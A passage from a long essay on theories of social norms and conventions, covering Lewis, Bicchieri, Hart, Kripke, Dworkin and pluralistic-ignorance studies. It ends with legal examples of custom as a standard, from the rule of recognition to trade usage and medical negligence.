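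The convention of driving on one side of the road is hard to fit into this scheme. Bicchieri observes that people blame a driver who ignores it, because he endangers others, and that such conventions tend to become social norms. But her definition allows social norms only in mixed-motive games, and choosing a side of the road is a coordination game. Perhaps she could reply that drivers do have mixed motives, because they are sometimes tempted to cross the line to overtake.

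### Attitudes without conduct

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood hold that a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of the members have the corresponding normative attitudes, and a significant proportion know that this is so. Their definition requires neither the conduct nor the conditional preference. Someone has a normative attitude towards queueing if she judges that people must queue, or is disposed to resent those who don't. Approval alone is not enough, since most people approve of giving blood but few resent those who never do it.

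This account easily handles the bribe-taking office, provided the officials think taking bribes is wrong and know their colleagues agree. It also covers moral norms, which Bicchieri keeps separate from social ones. Most people would refuse to kill a person they disliked even if killing became common, so their preference isn't conditional in the way her definition of a social norm requires. Brennan and his co-authors distinguish moral from social norms by the grounds people have for their judgements. A passenger explaining why one must queue for the bus will mention that people here queue, whereas someone explaining why one must not kill doesn't need to mention what people here do.

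Their account has a problem when people are wrong about one another's attitudes. Nobody can know that most of the group condemns something if most of the group doesn't. If everyone falsely believes that the others support a rule, the definition implies that there is no norm, only a widespread mistaken belief in one. Yet people may obey the rule and punish those who break it as if the norm were real.

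### Agreeing on what to punish

Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast put punishment at the centre of their model in *What Is Law?* (2012). A seller deals with two buyers, and no police force or court can make her keep her promises, so the buyers can only refuse to trade with her. Suppose, with invented figures, that the seller earns 3 from each buyer in each period and can gain an extra 4 by cheating one of them. If only the victim boycotts her for a period, she loses 3 and still comes out ahead, but if both buyers do, she loses 6 and ends up worse off than if she had not cheated.

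When a seller cheats one buyer, a second buyer loses nothing, and she would have to give up a purchase to join a boycott. She may still join to protect herself if she is cheated later, but only if she expects the first buyer to do the same for her. They also need to agree on what counts as cheating. If the goods arrive late after a storm, one buyer may call it a breach and the other bad luck.

A public classification of acts as wrongful or acceptable solves this problem, even if it doesn't quite match either buyer's own view. In the resulting equilibrium, each buyer boycotts the seller when her conduct is classified as wrongful, and expects the other to do the same. Each buyer must prefer supporting the classification to having no joint punishment at all.

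Hadfield and Weingast proposed this as an account of law, and medieval Iceland is one of their historical cases. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, describe how the Icelandic system worked. Courts decided who had committed an offence, and an elected "law speaker" who had memorised the law could settle any dispute about its content. Victims, rather than the state, had the right to collect fines, and a victim too weak to do so could sell the right to someone stronger.

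A bus queue has the same structure on a smaller scale. A passenger who protests alone when somebody pushes in may look rude, but if several people object, the offender will probably go to the back. The people in the queue also have to agree about awkward cases, such as a woman who steps out to read the timetable and then returns to her place. Unlike a legal system, a queue generally has nobody who can deliberately change what counts as pushing in.

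### Precedent in place of payoffs

Each of the game models depends on numbers or rankings that the theorist supplies, and small changes in them can reverse the result. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) try to explain norms without such numbers or rankings. They model a person as something like a language model that has absorbed a culture and acts by predicting what someone like her would do in a situation like hers.

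On an account drawn from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Suppose someone's memories were edited so that people had always answered the telephone with a word other than "hello". If she would then be less likely to say "hello" and more likely to say the other word, she is sensitive to precedent, and saying "hello" is a convention for her. The formal definition requires the probability of the new word to rise with the fraction of relevant memories replaced. People also learn skills by copying others, but a way of making bread isn't a convention if they copy it because it makes good bread.

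Leibo and colleagues define behaviour as normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages its opposite, across a society made up largely of strangers. They use "sanction" for any expression of approval or disapproval, including praise. A sanction doesn't have to reach the person it is about. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns something about how people think a prime minister should behave, even though the prime minister hasn't been punished.

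On this definition, the sanctioning has to rest on precedent, but the conduct does not. Leibo and colleagues give the example of skilled woodworking, which is a norm but not a convention, since other people encourage it but it also depends on what makes furniture stable. Making nuts to fit the usual bolt sizes is a convention without being a norm. A custom that only one family enforces is not a norm in their sense, because they reserve the word for rules among strangers.

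One theory divides norms into explicit and implicit ones. An explicit norm, such as a law or a proverb, has a standard wording. People have no standard way to state an implicit norm, such as how close to stand in conversation, though they mostly agree about when someone has broken it. In the theory's model, a person has to recall an explicit norm from memory before it can affect her behavior, while implicit norms are built into the network that makes her predictions. With enough repetition, an explicit norm can become implicit.

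One illustration of an implicit norm is a road where the posted limit is 65 miles an hour but the norm suggests driving at 75. A driver may keep to the limit one day and follow the traffic the next. However, "drive at 75 here" is as easy to state as "drive at 65", so this is a poor example of a norm that people can't put into words.

Leibo and colleagues think implicit norms usually prevail when they conflict with explicit ones, because people can talk themselves out of a rule they have to think about. Their earlier paper makes an exception for laws, which can override implicit norms in public when officials are able to punish. Part of the evidence is research in which people condemned acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, and continued to condemn them after failing to find a reason that survived questioning. This shows that a judgement can outlast the arguments for it, but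 it is much weaker evidence about which norm people will act on.

The requirement of precedent may also exclude too much. Most bystanders would object to a man kicking a small child, and they would probably still object if someone edited their memories of how others had reacted to such things. If their disapproval doesn't depend on precedent, the rule against kicking children doesn't meet the definition, even though it is among the clearest norms any community has. Leibo and colleagues could answer that people learn even these reactions from others, but that is an empirical claim and would need evidence.

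Leibo and colleagues also argue that their theory is simpler than rival theories because it needs no payoffs. But the network that makes the predictions has already learned from a culture full of norms. The theory is therefore better suited to explaining how norms persist and spread than how they began, and the researchers accept that it explains less about the origins of culture.

### Four cases

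The table applies the five definitions to the same cases.

| | Umbrellas in rain | Driving on one side | Queueing | A rule most people privately dislike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lewis | No convention | Convention | No convention while people would rather push in | No convention |
| Bicchieri | Habit | Convention that may become a social norm | Social norm | Social norm, if people think others expect it of them |
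| Brennan and co-authors | No norm | Norm | Norm | Norm only if people think they must follow it despite disliking it |
| Hadfield and Weingast | No norm | Norm, if people join in punishing offenders | Norm, if others back up a protest | Norm, if joint punishment continues |
| Leibo and colleagues | No norm | Convention and norm | Norm | Norm, if the pattern of sanctioning continues |

The sociologist Max Weber used umbrellas to make a similar point a century ago. When a shower starts, everyone in the street may open an umbrella at the same moment, each responding to the rain. Their behavior would be more uniform than that of people in most queues, yet none of the five accounts treats it as a norm.

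These accounts all treat driving on one side as more than a habit, though Lewis's and Bicchieri's can explain it without any punishment. Queueing fails Lewis's fourth condition if people want everyone else to queue but would like to push in themselves. It might meet the condition if they fear disapproval so much that they no longer want to push in. Either way, some details of queueing are conventional, such as whether people form one line for all the counters or a separate line for each.

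The definitions disagree most about the disliked rule in the last column. Lewis's definition excludes it because his fourth condition requires people to want others to conform, and those who dislike a rule would generally be glad to see fewer people follow it. Bicchieri uses the example of the veil. She thinks that many Muslim women may wear it without believing that anyone ought to, because each supposes that most other people regard it as a religious duty. Since none of them says that she doesn't believe in the duty, each takes the others' veils as evidence that they do. On Bicchieri's account, this is still a social norm. Brennan and his co-authors would need to know whether enough people actually believe in the duty, regardless of what the women suppose.

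### When people misjudge one another

Psychologists call this situation pluralistic ignorance. People behave alike in public, and each wrongly believes that her private opinion differs from everyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of landlords who underestimated one another's willingness to rent to unmarried couples. To show that pluralistic ignorance exists, a researcher has to measure separately what people think and what they believe others think, then compare both with what people do.

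In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller compared how Princeton University students felt about drinking with how they thought other students felt. In the first study, 132 undergraduates rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Their own ratings averaged about 5.3, but they put the average student at about 7.0. If the sample was typical of the university, these figures can't both be right. Students may have understated their own comfort to researchers, which would exaggerate the gap. But a real gap could easily arise, since students see one another drinking at parties and seldom hear anyone express doubts about it.

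In a later study, Prentice and Miller questioned second-year students about drinking in September and again in December. Over the term, the men's own attitudes moved towards what they had believed the average student's to be, while the women's did not. The men's false belief about the group's opinion was becoming less false because they were changing their own opinions to fit it. A survey in December would have found more genuine support for drinking than one in September, but would not have shown what caused the increase.

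Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott went further in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) by correcting people's beliefs and observing what they did next. They recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where few women had jobs outside the home and husbands usually had the final say. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. Each man privately stated whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room had said yes. About 87% had said yes, but the average guess was 63%.

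The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would match her with jobs. Among the men who were told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, the researchers reached about three quarters of the men by telephone. In the informed group, 16% reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. The shares reporting that their wives had interviewed for one were 6% and 1%. The difference in employment was small and not statistically significant.

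Husbands were chosen at random to hear the figure, so the difference in sign-ups is good evidence that people's beliefs about what others think affect what they do. It doesn't show exactly how. A husband who learned that his neighbours approved might have feared their disapproval less, or might have concluded that so many people were unlikely to be wrong about women's work. The results on applications also rely on the husbands' own reports.

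The average guess of 63% fits poorly with the psychologists' definition of an injunctive norm as what *most* people approve or disapprove of. The typical man already believed that most of the others supported women working, so if only a perceived majority mattered, learning the true figure should have changed little. But a man who thinks that a third of his neighbours disapprove may still expect gossip, and a third may well be "enough" in Bicchieri's sense. Her definition doesn't specify a threshold, which makes it hard to test but allows it to cover this case.

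Bicchieri's account therefore seems better at predicting what people will do while they are mistaken about each other's beliefs, while *Explaining Norms* is better at identifying what they would stand by if they knew each other's opinions. An observer who records only conduct can't tell whether people would still stand by it if they knew what others thought. In Riyadh, she would have seen that few women worked and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that most men opposed women working.

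The difference also affects how a norm can end. A rule that survives because people misjudge what others think may weaken once they learn the truth, and Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour can decay very quickly when people discover how many others break them. Learning what others prefer would not have the same effect on a convention. Even if every driver knew that all the others preferred to drive on the right, it would be dangerous to switch before they did. Sweden changed from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 by announcing the date and hour in advance, so each driver could expect the others to change at the same time.

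## Whether a regularity is enough to make a rule

Accounts of conventions and social norms explain them by what people do, expect, resent and punish. Taken as far as it will go, this approach leads to the following argument:

1. A norm holds in a community if, and only if, its members treat some conduct as standard.
2. Members treat conduct as standard when they regularly do it, expect it, approve of it or punish departures from it.
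3. An observer can find and count all these regularities.
4. So an observer who knew all of a community's regularities would know which norms hold there.
5. If a norm holds in a community, its members ought to follow it.
6. So the observer would also know what the members ought to do.

Someone can accept the first four steps without accepting the rest. The fourth step concerns only norm statements, which are true or false reports that a norm holds. The sixth is far more ambitious because it would make ethics an empirical subject, studied through fieldwork.

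### Habits and rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the second step lets in mere habits. Perry (2012), in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, quotes Hart's examples from *The Concept of Law* (1961): everyone in a group may drink tea at breakfast, or go to the cinema every week, without any rule requiring it. Habits differ from rules in how people respond when someone departs from the pattern. A woman who has coffee instead may surprise her family, but she hasn't done anything wrong. If a man keeps his hat on in a church where men take theirs off, the others criticise him and think his departure justifies the criticism.

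Hart called the attitude behind such criticism the internal point of view. People take this attitude towards a pattern when they use it as a standard for judging their own conduct and everyone else's. Kaplan (2021), in *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules*, gives the example of crossing a street. Most people walk across rather than skip, and most cross at the crosswalk. An observer could predict both, but people regard skipping as merely unusual and crossing elsewhere as forbidden. The attitude need not be moral, since a chess player can object to an illegal move without thinking it immoral. A person can also be subject to a rule without taking this attitude. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who wants to know only what the courts will do to him, much like the driver who slows down only to avoid fines.

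Philosophers usually credit Hart with a "practice theory", according to which a rule exists if enough people in a group regularly do something and enough of them take the internal point of view towards it. Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, argues that Hart had no such theory and was only reminding readers how following a rule differs from sharing a habit. Even if Adams is right, the theory is worth testing.

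A defender of the argument can reply that criticism is a regularity too. Instead of counting bare heads, the observer should count how often people object to a hat, and note whether bystanders support them and whether the man apologises. His response matters because a crowd may jeer at the visiting goalkeeper every week without anyone, including the goalkeeper, thinking he has broken a rule. *The Force of Norms?* describes Hart as holding that people accept criticism as legitimate when it rests on the shared standard.

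Looking for the regularity in criticism rather than conduct also helps with rules that match no regular conduct within the group. In the 1980s the social scientist Marek Kaminski was a political prisoner in Poland, where a caste called the grypsmen dominated the prisons. A new inmate who wanted to join them had to go through a frightening ritual called baptism. Perry points out that this rule applied only to newcomers, so no one could comply with it while he was a grypsman. It was still the grypsmen's rule, because they taught it to one another and enforced it. Perry concludes that a group has a rule when its members accept that someone ought to do something. He adds that they can accept this and act on it whatever they privately believe.

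The same change gives an observer better evidence about new norms. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) ask when a phrase that people borrow from language models has become a norm among them. They don't think frequent use is enough, so they also look for editors or teachers who correct other wordings, people who expect the phrase and think others expect it of them, and style guides or marking schemes that include it.

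But criticisms are harder to count than hats, because the observer has to know what each one is about. A frown in church might be about the hat or about the sermon. If she identifies the relevant frowns as the ones people give for breaking the rule, she has used the idea of a rule to explain what a rule is. Adams notices the same apparent circularity in the usual statement of the practice theory, which mentions people's appeals to "the rule".

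### One record, many rules

An observer who records only what people do may find that their behavior fits more than one rule. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. He does it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and sincerely believes he is going on in the same way. His earlier exercises don't prove him wrong, because none went past 1,000. Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined a function, "quus", that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever worked with numbers below 57, all her past answers fit both functions, and Kripke asked what makes it true that she was adding.

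Here is an invented record of who boarded a bus first on four mornings.

| Day | First to arrive | Second to arrive | First to board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Woman, 70 | Man, 30 | Woman, 70 |
| Tuesday | Man, 55 | Woman, 20 | Man, 55 |
| Wednesday | Woman, 41 | Boy, 12 | Woman, 41 |
| Thursday | Man, 64 | Woman, 35 | Man, 64 |

At least three rules fit every line:

- Whoever arrived first boards first.
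- The oldest person boards first.
- Up to and including Thursday, whoever arrived first boards first. After that, whoever arrived last does.

On Friday a student of 19 arrives, then a man of 80, then a woman of 45. Under the first rule the student boards first, under the second the man does, and under the third the woman does. More observation would test the rule about age, since sooner or later a younger person will arrive before an older one. But the observer can never eliminate every rival, because someone can always invent a rule that changes the day after the record ends. If three people wait on each of the next ten days, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible lists of who boards first, and for each list there is a rule that fits both it and the record.

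Mistakes make this worse. Suppose a man pushes in on the following Monday. The observer could write down "first come, first served" with one violation, or "first come, first served, except on the second Monday" with none. Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), compared this to gerrymandering, where politicians draw district boundaries to get the result they want. Some pattern fits whatever people do, so if a rule were only a pattern in conduct, nobody could break one.

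Choosing the simplest pattern is sound advice for an observer, and anyone who learns from examples has to do something like it. In a 1983 paper, David Lewis went further and suggested that some ways of grouping things are objectively more natural than others, and that people's thoughts tend to be about the natural ones. But the simplest pattern can still be the wrong one, because real rules have untidy exceptions. Perhaps everyone at the stop would let a heavily pregnant woman board first, and none happened to come that week. An observer who chose the simplest pattern would then be wrong about the rule, so simplicity can't determine what the rule is.

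Dispositions seem to fill that gap, because they include what the passengers *would* do if a pregnant woman came, whether or not one ever does. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. On dark, crowded evenings, the passengers may regularly misremember who came first and let the wrong person on. If the rule is whatever they are disposed to do, they are still following it perfectly. A defender might count only the dispositions of passengers who are paying attention, but must then say what they should pay attention to. The natural answer is the order of arrival, which assumes the rule that the dispositions were supposed to identify.

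Sanctions look more promising, because they separate a mistake from an exception. Passengers scolded the man who pushed in on Monday, but they wouldn't scold a pregnant woman for doing the same. What people say when they object also narrows down the rule. Kaplan observes that people judge conduct only under descriptions they actually use. Hardly anyone dips a credit card in hydrochloric acid, and everyone would think it foolish, but there is no rule against it because people don't think about one another's conduct in those terms. Passengers complain "I was here first" and never "I am older" or "it's only Thursday", so the rule about arrival is more likely than its two rivals to be their rule.

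Brandom replied that a sanction can itself be correct or mistaken. Suppose people in a queue scold a woman for pushing in, then apologise when she explains that she had only stepped out to read the timetable. If wrong conduct were simply whatever gets a scolding, they would have nothing to apologise for. The theory could instead define wrong conduct as what *deserves* a scolding, but that explains one norm by means of another. A second sanction, for people who scold unfairly, could be unfair too. The record also contains only a finite number of scoldings, so they fit many patterns, just as the boardings did. Brandom concluded that an explanation of norms has to use normative terms at every level.

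He is probably right that nobody can define a rule in terms of bare movements and noises. But this is a weaker objection to the fourth step of the argument, which is about what an observer could know. Children face the same problem when they learn to queue, and they manage because they find the same continuations natural as adults do. Kripke also ended by emphasising agreement. On his account, others count someone as adding if her answers generally match the ones they are inclined to give. For a rule like queueing, there may be nothing to get right beyond settled agreement. If every passenger had heard the woman's story, thought it over, and still held that people who step out lose their place, it is hard to see how they could all be wrong about their own rule.

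So the record is enough only for an observer who already shares the community's sense of which cases are alike. A machine that groups cases differently could match what the passengers did on every recorded morning and still send the wrong person to the front on Friday.

### Rules without practice and practice without rules

Even when the content of a rule is fixed, people's practice may not match it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1972), in *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, imagined a vegetarian who says that nobody has the right to kill animals for food. Nearly everyone around her eats meat, so no social practice supports her. She thinks the duty already exists, and offers it as a reason for society to adopt a new rule. Adams adds the example of our duties to future generations, which most of us may be failing to meet. Adams also cites Joseph Raz's example that people can believe promises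 ought to be kept even if they have never belonged to a community that practised the rule.

These examples refute the claim that all duties come from practices, but not the narrower claim that a community's norms do. The vegetarian would agree that her community permits eating meat, since that is her complaint. She and an observer can agree on what the norm is and disagree only about whether it is good.

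A practice that seems to involve no rule is harder to deal with. People generally stand back from the kerb on a busy road, and they would warn someone who didn't. Adams cites this as a practice that gives people reasons but isn't a rule. In 1971 the philosopher G. J. Warnock made the point with cricket, and Kaplan retells it with baseball. A rule requires a batter to leave the plate after three strikes. Fielders also move closer in when a weak batter comes up, and spectators criticise a fielder who stays back. This conduct is regular and people take the internal point of view towards it, so it meets both conditions of the practice theory. Yet baseball has no rule that fielders must move in. They do it because everyone accepts that there is a good reason to. According to Kaplan, most philosophers who discuss the example in print regard it as a decisive refutation of the theory.

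Kaplan thinks there *is* a rule here, though it belongs to accepted strategy and not to baseball. He uses a distinction from John Rawls. A summary rule sums up what people think there is reason to do anyway, so it can be mistaken. For example, a popular rule says everyone should drink eight glasses of water a day, but people with a normal diet can be healthy on much less. The three-strikes rule doesn't sum up anything, so it can't be mistaken in that way. A fielder with better statistics might be right to break the rule about moving in, just as someone might be right to drink less water. Both rules still exist as standards by which people judge one another.

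This is a good defence of the practice theory, but it widens the word "rule" so much that Kaplan offers to speak of "normative standards" instead. An observer who only counts criticisms will find it hard to tell calling someone foolish from calling someone out for breaking a norm. Dworkin's distinction between what a person ought to do, all things considered, and what she has a duty to do offers a way to separate them. Others can demand that she do her duty. Passengers can demand that a man go to the back of the queue, whereas a stranger at the kerb can only advise him to step back, so an observer who wants to find out what a community requires has to look for demands.

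Dworkin also argued that people can agree in a judgement without holding it because others do. He called this concurrent morality, as opposed to conventional morality, a distinction close to the one Brennan and his co-authors draw between moral and social norms. The churchgoers would give up the rule about hats if the custom ended, but not the rule against lying. Ordinarily, people treat both rules the same way: they mostly comply, cite the rule and condemn offenders. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to find out what members would think if everyone else stopped complying. Otherwise, she may expect the rule against lying to lapse as easily as the one about hats. Still, "this community has a norm against lying" is true either way, because a norm statement doesn't have to give the members' grounds.

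In Dworkin's most damaging example, half the churchgoers think baby boys must take off their bonnets in church and the other half disagree. Everyone knows all the facts about what people do and think. If shared practice constitutes the rule, there is no rule about babies, and both sides are wrong to appeal to one. But both appeal to "the rule about hats", and each thinks the other has misunderstood it.

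One could answer that the churchgoers agree on the wording, "men must take off their hats", and are only unsure whether "men" includes babies. Dworkin replied that the wording is an accident, because the same people with the same habits might have been used to saying that only women may cover their heads, and then nobody would be arguing about the word "men". Another answer is that practice settles a minimum and leaves the rest open. Dworkin objected to this by pointing to the formal courtesies that men once extended to women. Most people said that women had a right to these courtesies, but someone who found them insulting would have denied that the practice created any duty at all.

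His own view was that a practice helps to *justify* a rule but is not itself a rule. Because men take off their hats in church, keeping one on has become a way of giving offence, and people have come to expect bare heads. These are reasons to think that men have a duty to take off their hats. Members can disagree about how far the reasons go, and some may think that parents can insult the congregation by leaving a bonnet on their baby.

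This describes the churchgoers' argument better than the practice theory does. But a visitor can still learn whether to take off his hat by watching the congregation. If he has a baby with him, the accurate statement of the norm is that the congregation hasn't agreed about babies' bonnets. The fourth step of the argument therefore holds for what a community has settled. Deciding an unsettled case takes more than a description, and the people who disagree about it will want a justification.

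### From "is" to "ought"

The fifth step, that members ought to follow whatever norms hold, is where Hume's objection applies. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he noticed that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how one follows from the other. A description of practice, however complete, gives no conclusion about what anyone ought to do unless a premise about what people ought to do is added. (Logicians know of trick exceptions. Arthur Prior, a New Zealander, derived from the popularity of tea in England that either tea is popular there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid, but nobody could use it to find out how to treat New Zealanders.)

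In 1964, John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from an "is" using the example of a promise. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." Jones has then promised to pay, so he has placed himself under an obligation, so he is under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Searle held that each step follows from what promising is, perhaps with some uncontroversial additions. But an anthropologist who thought the institution of promising foolish could still report that Jones has an obligation under its rules, much as someone who dislikes chess can report that a bishop may not move straight ahead. The derivation seems to establish what the institution requires of Jones. To conclude that he has good reason to pay, one must also think that the institution deserves support, or that letting Smith down would be wrong.

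Kaplan defends the practice theory in a similar way. The internal point of view is an evaluation, but it is a plain fact that people take it. Law and etiquette are normative in the sense that they consist of rules that forbid some acts and permit others, and facts about conduct and attitudes can explain that. Whether anyone should give those rules weight is a separate question. Some philosophers would reject even this separation. Greenberg, in *On Practices and the Law*, argues that non-normative facts can't by themselves determine the content of the law, while Ram Neta thinks that social facts can in general determine normative facts, including moral ones. They disagree about what legal and moral facts consist in, not just about what can be deduced from a description.

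The modest claim is compatible with Hume's objection, because stating a norm doesn't prescribe any action. The fifth step looked plausible only because "ought" is ambiguous. The step is trivial if "ought" means "is required by the norm", and doubtful if it means "has good reason to".

### What gives a rule weight

Kaplan asks when a person should treat a rule as a reason to do something. Take a school dress code that requires collared shirts. A pupil has a reason to follow it if the school will punish her for breaking it, if breaking it would hurt someone's feelings, or if she has promised to follow it. If nothing like this applies, the slightest reason to wear another shirt is enough to justify wearing it. The code still exists and forbids the other shirt, but it has no weight in her decision.

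For the bus queue, the complete reasoning might go like this:

1. People at this stop treat pushing in as a ground for complaint.
2. They rely on keeping their places, so someone who pushes in delays and insults them.
3. People ought not to delay and insult others without a good enough reason.
4. Being slightly late is not a good enough reason.
5. So someone who is slightly late ought not to push in.

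The first line is a norm statement, and the norm it describes helps make the second line true, much as the custom about hats makes it offensive to keep one on. The third and fourth lines are judgements about what people ought to do, and we would not learn them by watching the queue for another year.

People who accept a rule rarely go through all this. *Practical Reason and Norms* (Raz, 1999) explains why by treating a rule as both a reason to do what it requires and an "exclusionary" reason not to act on some of the considerations against it. Perry quotes Raz's example of a revolutionary who has vowed to disregard the law. When he considers stealing money from a neighbour for the cause, the harm to the neighbour and the risk of arrest still count, but the law doesn't, however much it would otherwise matter. Similarly, a passenger who accepts the queue doesn't weigh her impatience against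 it every morning. An observer can find out that passengers disregard their impatience, but whether they are right to do so depends on lines three and four.

A program that learned to predict complaints at the bus stop would have at most the first line and part of the second. Suppose a company builds a delivery robot that has to share a lift with people who queue for it. The company must decide that the robot should wait its turn, and its reason affects what it builds. If it trains the robot only to avoid complaints, it may get a robot like Holmes's bad man, going ahead whenever nobody is likely to object. If it wants to spare people the delay, it will make the robot wait even for those who never complain. The company can have good reasons for its decision without settling whether a robot can have reasons.

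### The claim that remains

The first four steps hold in a narrower form. A norm exists in a community when enough of its members regularly treat departures as grounds for criticism, demand compliance, and accept criticism of their own departures as legitimate. They need not all follow the norm, and those who do need not follow it because others do. These regularities make a norm statement true in the cases the members have settled, and an observer can learn them if she sees the same similarities between cases as the members do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that any definition of a norm gives necessary and sufficient conditions, and prefers a cluster of features that norms have to different degrees. The account given here is therefore safer as a description of clear cases.

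The last two steps fail. On the road with four numbers, an observer who knew every regularity still couldn't conclude that drivers should go 30 past the school without adding that they ought not to put children at that much risk.

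## Common practice as a standard in law and the professions

Institutions sometimes have rules that turn what is usual into what is required. For example, a commercial code can require judges to interpret contracts in light of what traders usually do, which gives ordinary practice legal force. But judges have also told a defendant that doing what the rest of his trade did was no excuse.

### The practice behind the law

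A road's posted limit of 50 km/h does not depend on how people drive there. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart argued that law still depends on a practice, that of officials. If a driver asks why she must obey the sign, a British lawyer can cite the local council's order and the Act of Parliament that gave the council the power to make it. If she asks why an Act of Parliament is law, the lawyer has nothing higher to cite. British judges and officials treat what Parliament enacts as law, and they criticise colleagues who don't. Hart called this shared standard the rule of recognition.

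The rule of recognition is neither legally valid nor invalid, because there is no further rule to test it by. Hart compared it to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. He thought a legal system exists when people generally obey its laws and its officials take the internal point of view towards the rule of recognition. Ordinary citizens need not accept this rule or even know about it. A country can have a legal system even if many drivers slow down only to avoid fines, but it would hardly have one if its judges had the same attitude to the law.

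Since the rule rests on what officials do, they can change it by acting differently. In 1990 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set aside an Act of Parliament because it conflicted with European Community law. The legal scholar William Wade called this a revolution. Others replied that the judges were only obeying an earlier Act, which required them to give European law priority. Both sides agreed on what the judges had done but disagreed about whether the rule had changed. Dworkin's churchgoers disagree in a similar way about whether babies must remove their bonnets.

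### Custom among states

Custom plays a larger role in international law because states have no parliament above them. The Statute of the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, requires the court's judges to apply custom "as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". Lawyers take this to mean that states must generally behave in a certain way and must do so because they believe the law requires it. The second requirement is known as *opinio juris*.

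The Court explained the difference in its *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment of 1969. West Germany disagreed about how to divide the seabed with Denmark and the Netherlands, which wanted to use equidistance. This method draws a boundary so that every point on it is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. Germany's coast curves inwards between its neighbours' coasts, so the two boundaries would have met not far out and left Germany a small share. A 1958 convention provided for equidistance, but Germany had never ratified it, so its neighbours had to argue that equidistance had become custom, which binds states even without a treaty.

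In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that customary law bound West Germany to divide the seabed by equidistance, meaning along a line equally far from each country's coast. They cited about fifteen cases in which states had used the method. The International Court of Justice held, by eleven votes to six, that this didn't establish a custom binding on West Germany. More than half of the states concerned had joined the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf or were about to, so they were presumably applying a treaty. The others had drawn equidistant lines, but nothing showed that they thought the law required it. The court observed that states follow many rules of ceremony and protocol almost without exception, out of courtesy or tradition, with no sense of legal duty.

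The Court thus applied something like Hart's distinction between habits and rules to governments. It faced the same difficulty with evidence, since governments seldom explain why they do what other governments do. Judge Tanaka, who dissented, thought the only practical way to establish opinio juris was to infer it from the practice and the need for that practice. If judges infer it too readily, requiring opinio juris adds nothing to the requirement of a common practice.

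Opinio juris also makes it hard to explain how a custom begins. If the first states to follow a practice must believe that the law already requires it, they are mistaken. A common answer is that a new custom can start as a claim. In 1945 President Truman announced that the United States controlled the resources of the seabed off its coasts. Instead of protesting, several other states made similar claims, and within a few years the claimed right appeared to be law.

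### Usage among traders

The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted in some form, defines trade usage as a practice regular enough "to justify an expectation that it will be observed". In Bicchieri's terms, this is an empirical expectation. Traders need not think that the law requires the practice, because the contract makes it binding.

In *Hurst v. Lake* (1932), a buyer had agreed to pay five dollars a ton less for any horse-meat scraps with under 50% protein. Much of the delivery contained between 49.5% and 50%, so the buyer took the discount. The seller replied that people in the trade counted anything from 49.5% as 50%, and the Supreme Court of Oregon allowed him to try to prove it. The contract's literal wording favored the buyer, but both parties were in the trade, and each could expect the other to know how the trade rounded its figures. If they had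 wanted an exact 50%, they could have written that the trade's rounding didn't apply.

Trade custom can serve as a legal standard only if it is settled. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein (1999) studied American merchants who tried to write down the customs of trades such as hay, grain and silk in the early twentieth century. The merchants often found that they disagreed about what the customs were. Two expert witnesses may therefore honestly give a judge incompatible accounts of the same custom.

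### Careless trades and responsible doctors

In the same year as the horse-meat case, Judge Learned Hand decided *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs had lost barges of coal in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather forecasts that persuaded other tugs to take shelter. The tugs' owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Hand replied that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Courts must ultimately decide what is required, he wrote, because some precautions are so important that leaving them out is inexcusable even if everyone does it.

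The trial judge had found that almost all such tugs carried a radio, and Hand thought there was no settled custom either way. The case is therefore not a clear example of a judge condemning an entire industry, though lawyers often cite it as one. Hand's principle has lasted, but he didn't need it to find against an owner who had arguably fallen below common practice.

English courts took a different approach to doctors. John Bolam broke both hips in 1954 during electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to cause a seizure. His doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant or held him down. Other doctors did one or the other, but the profession was divided. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. The jury found for the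 hospital. Under this test, a doctor may follow a practice that only a minority of doctors accept, as long as that minority is responsible.

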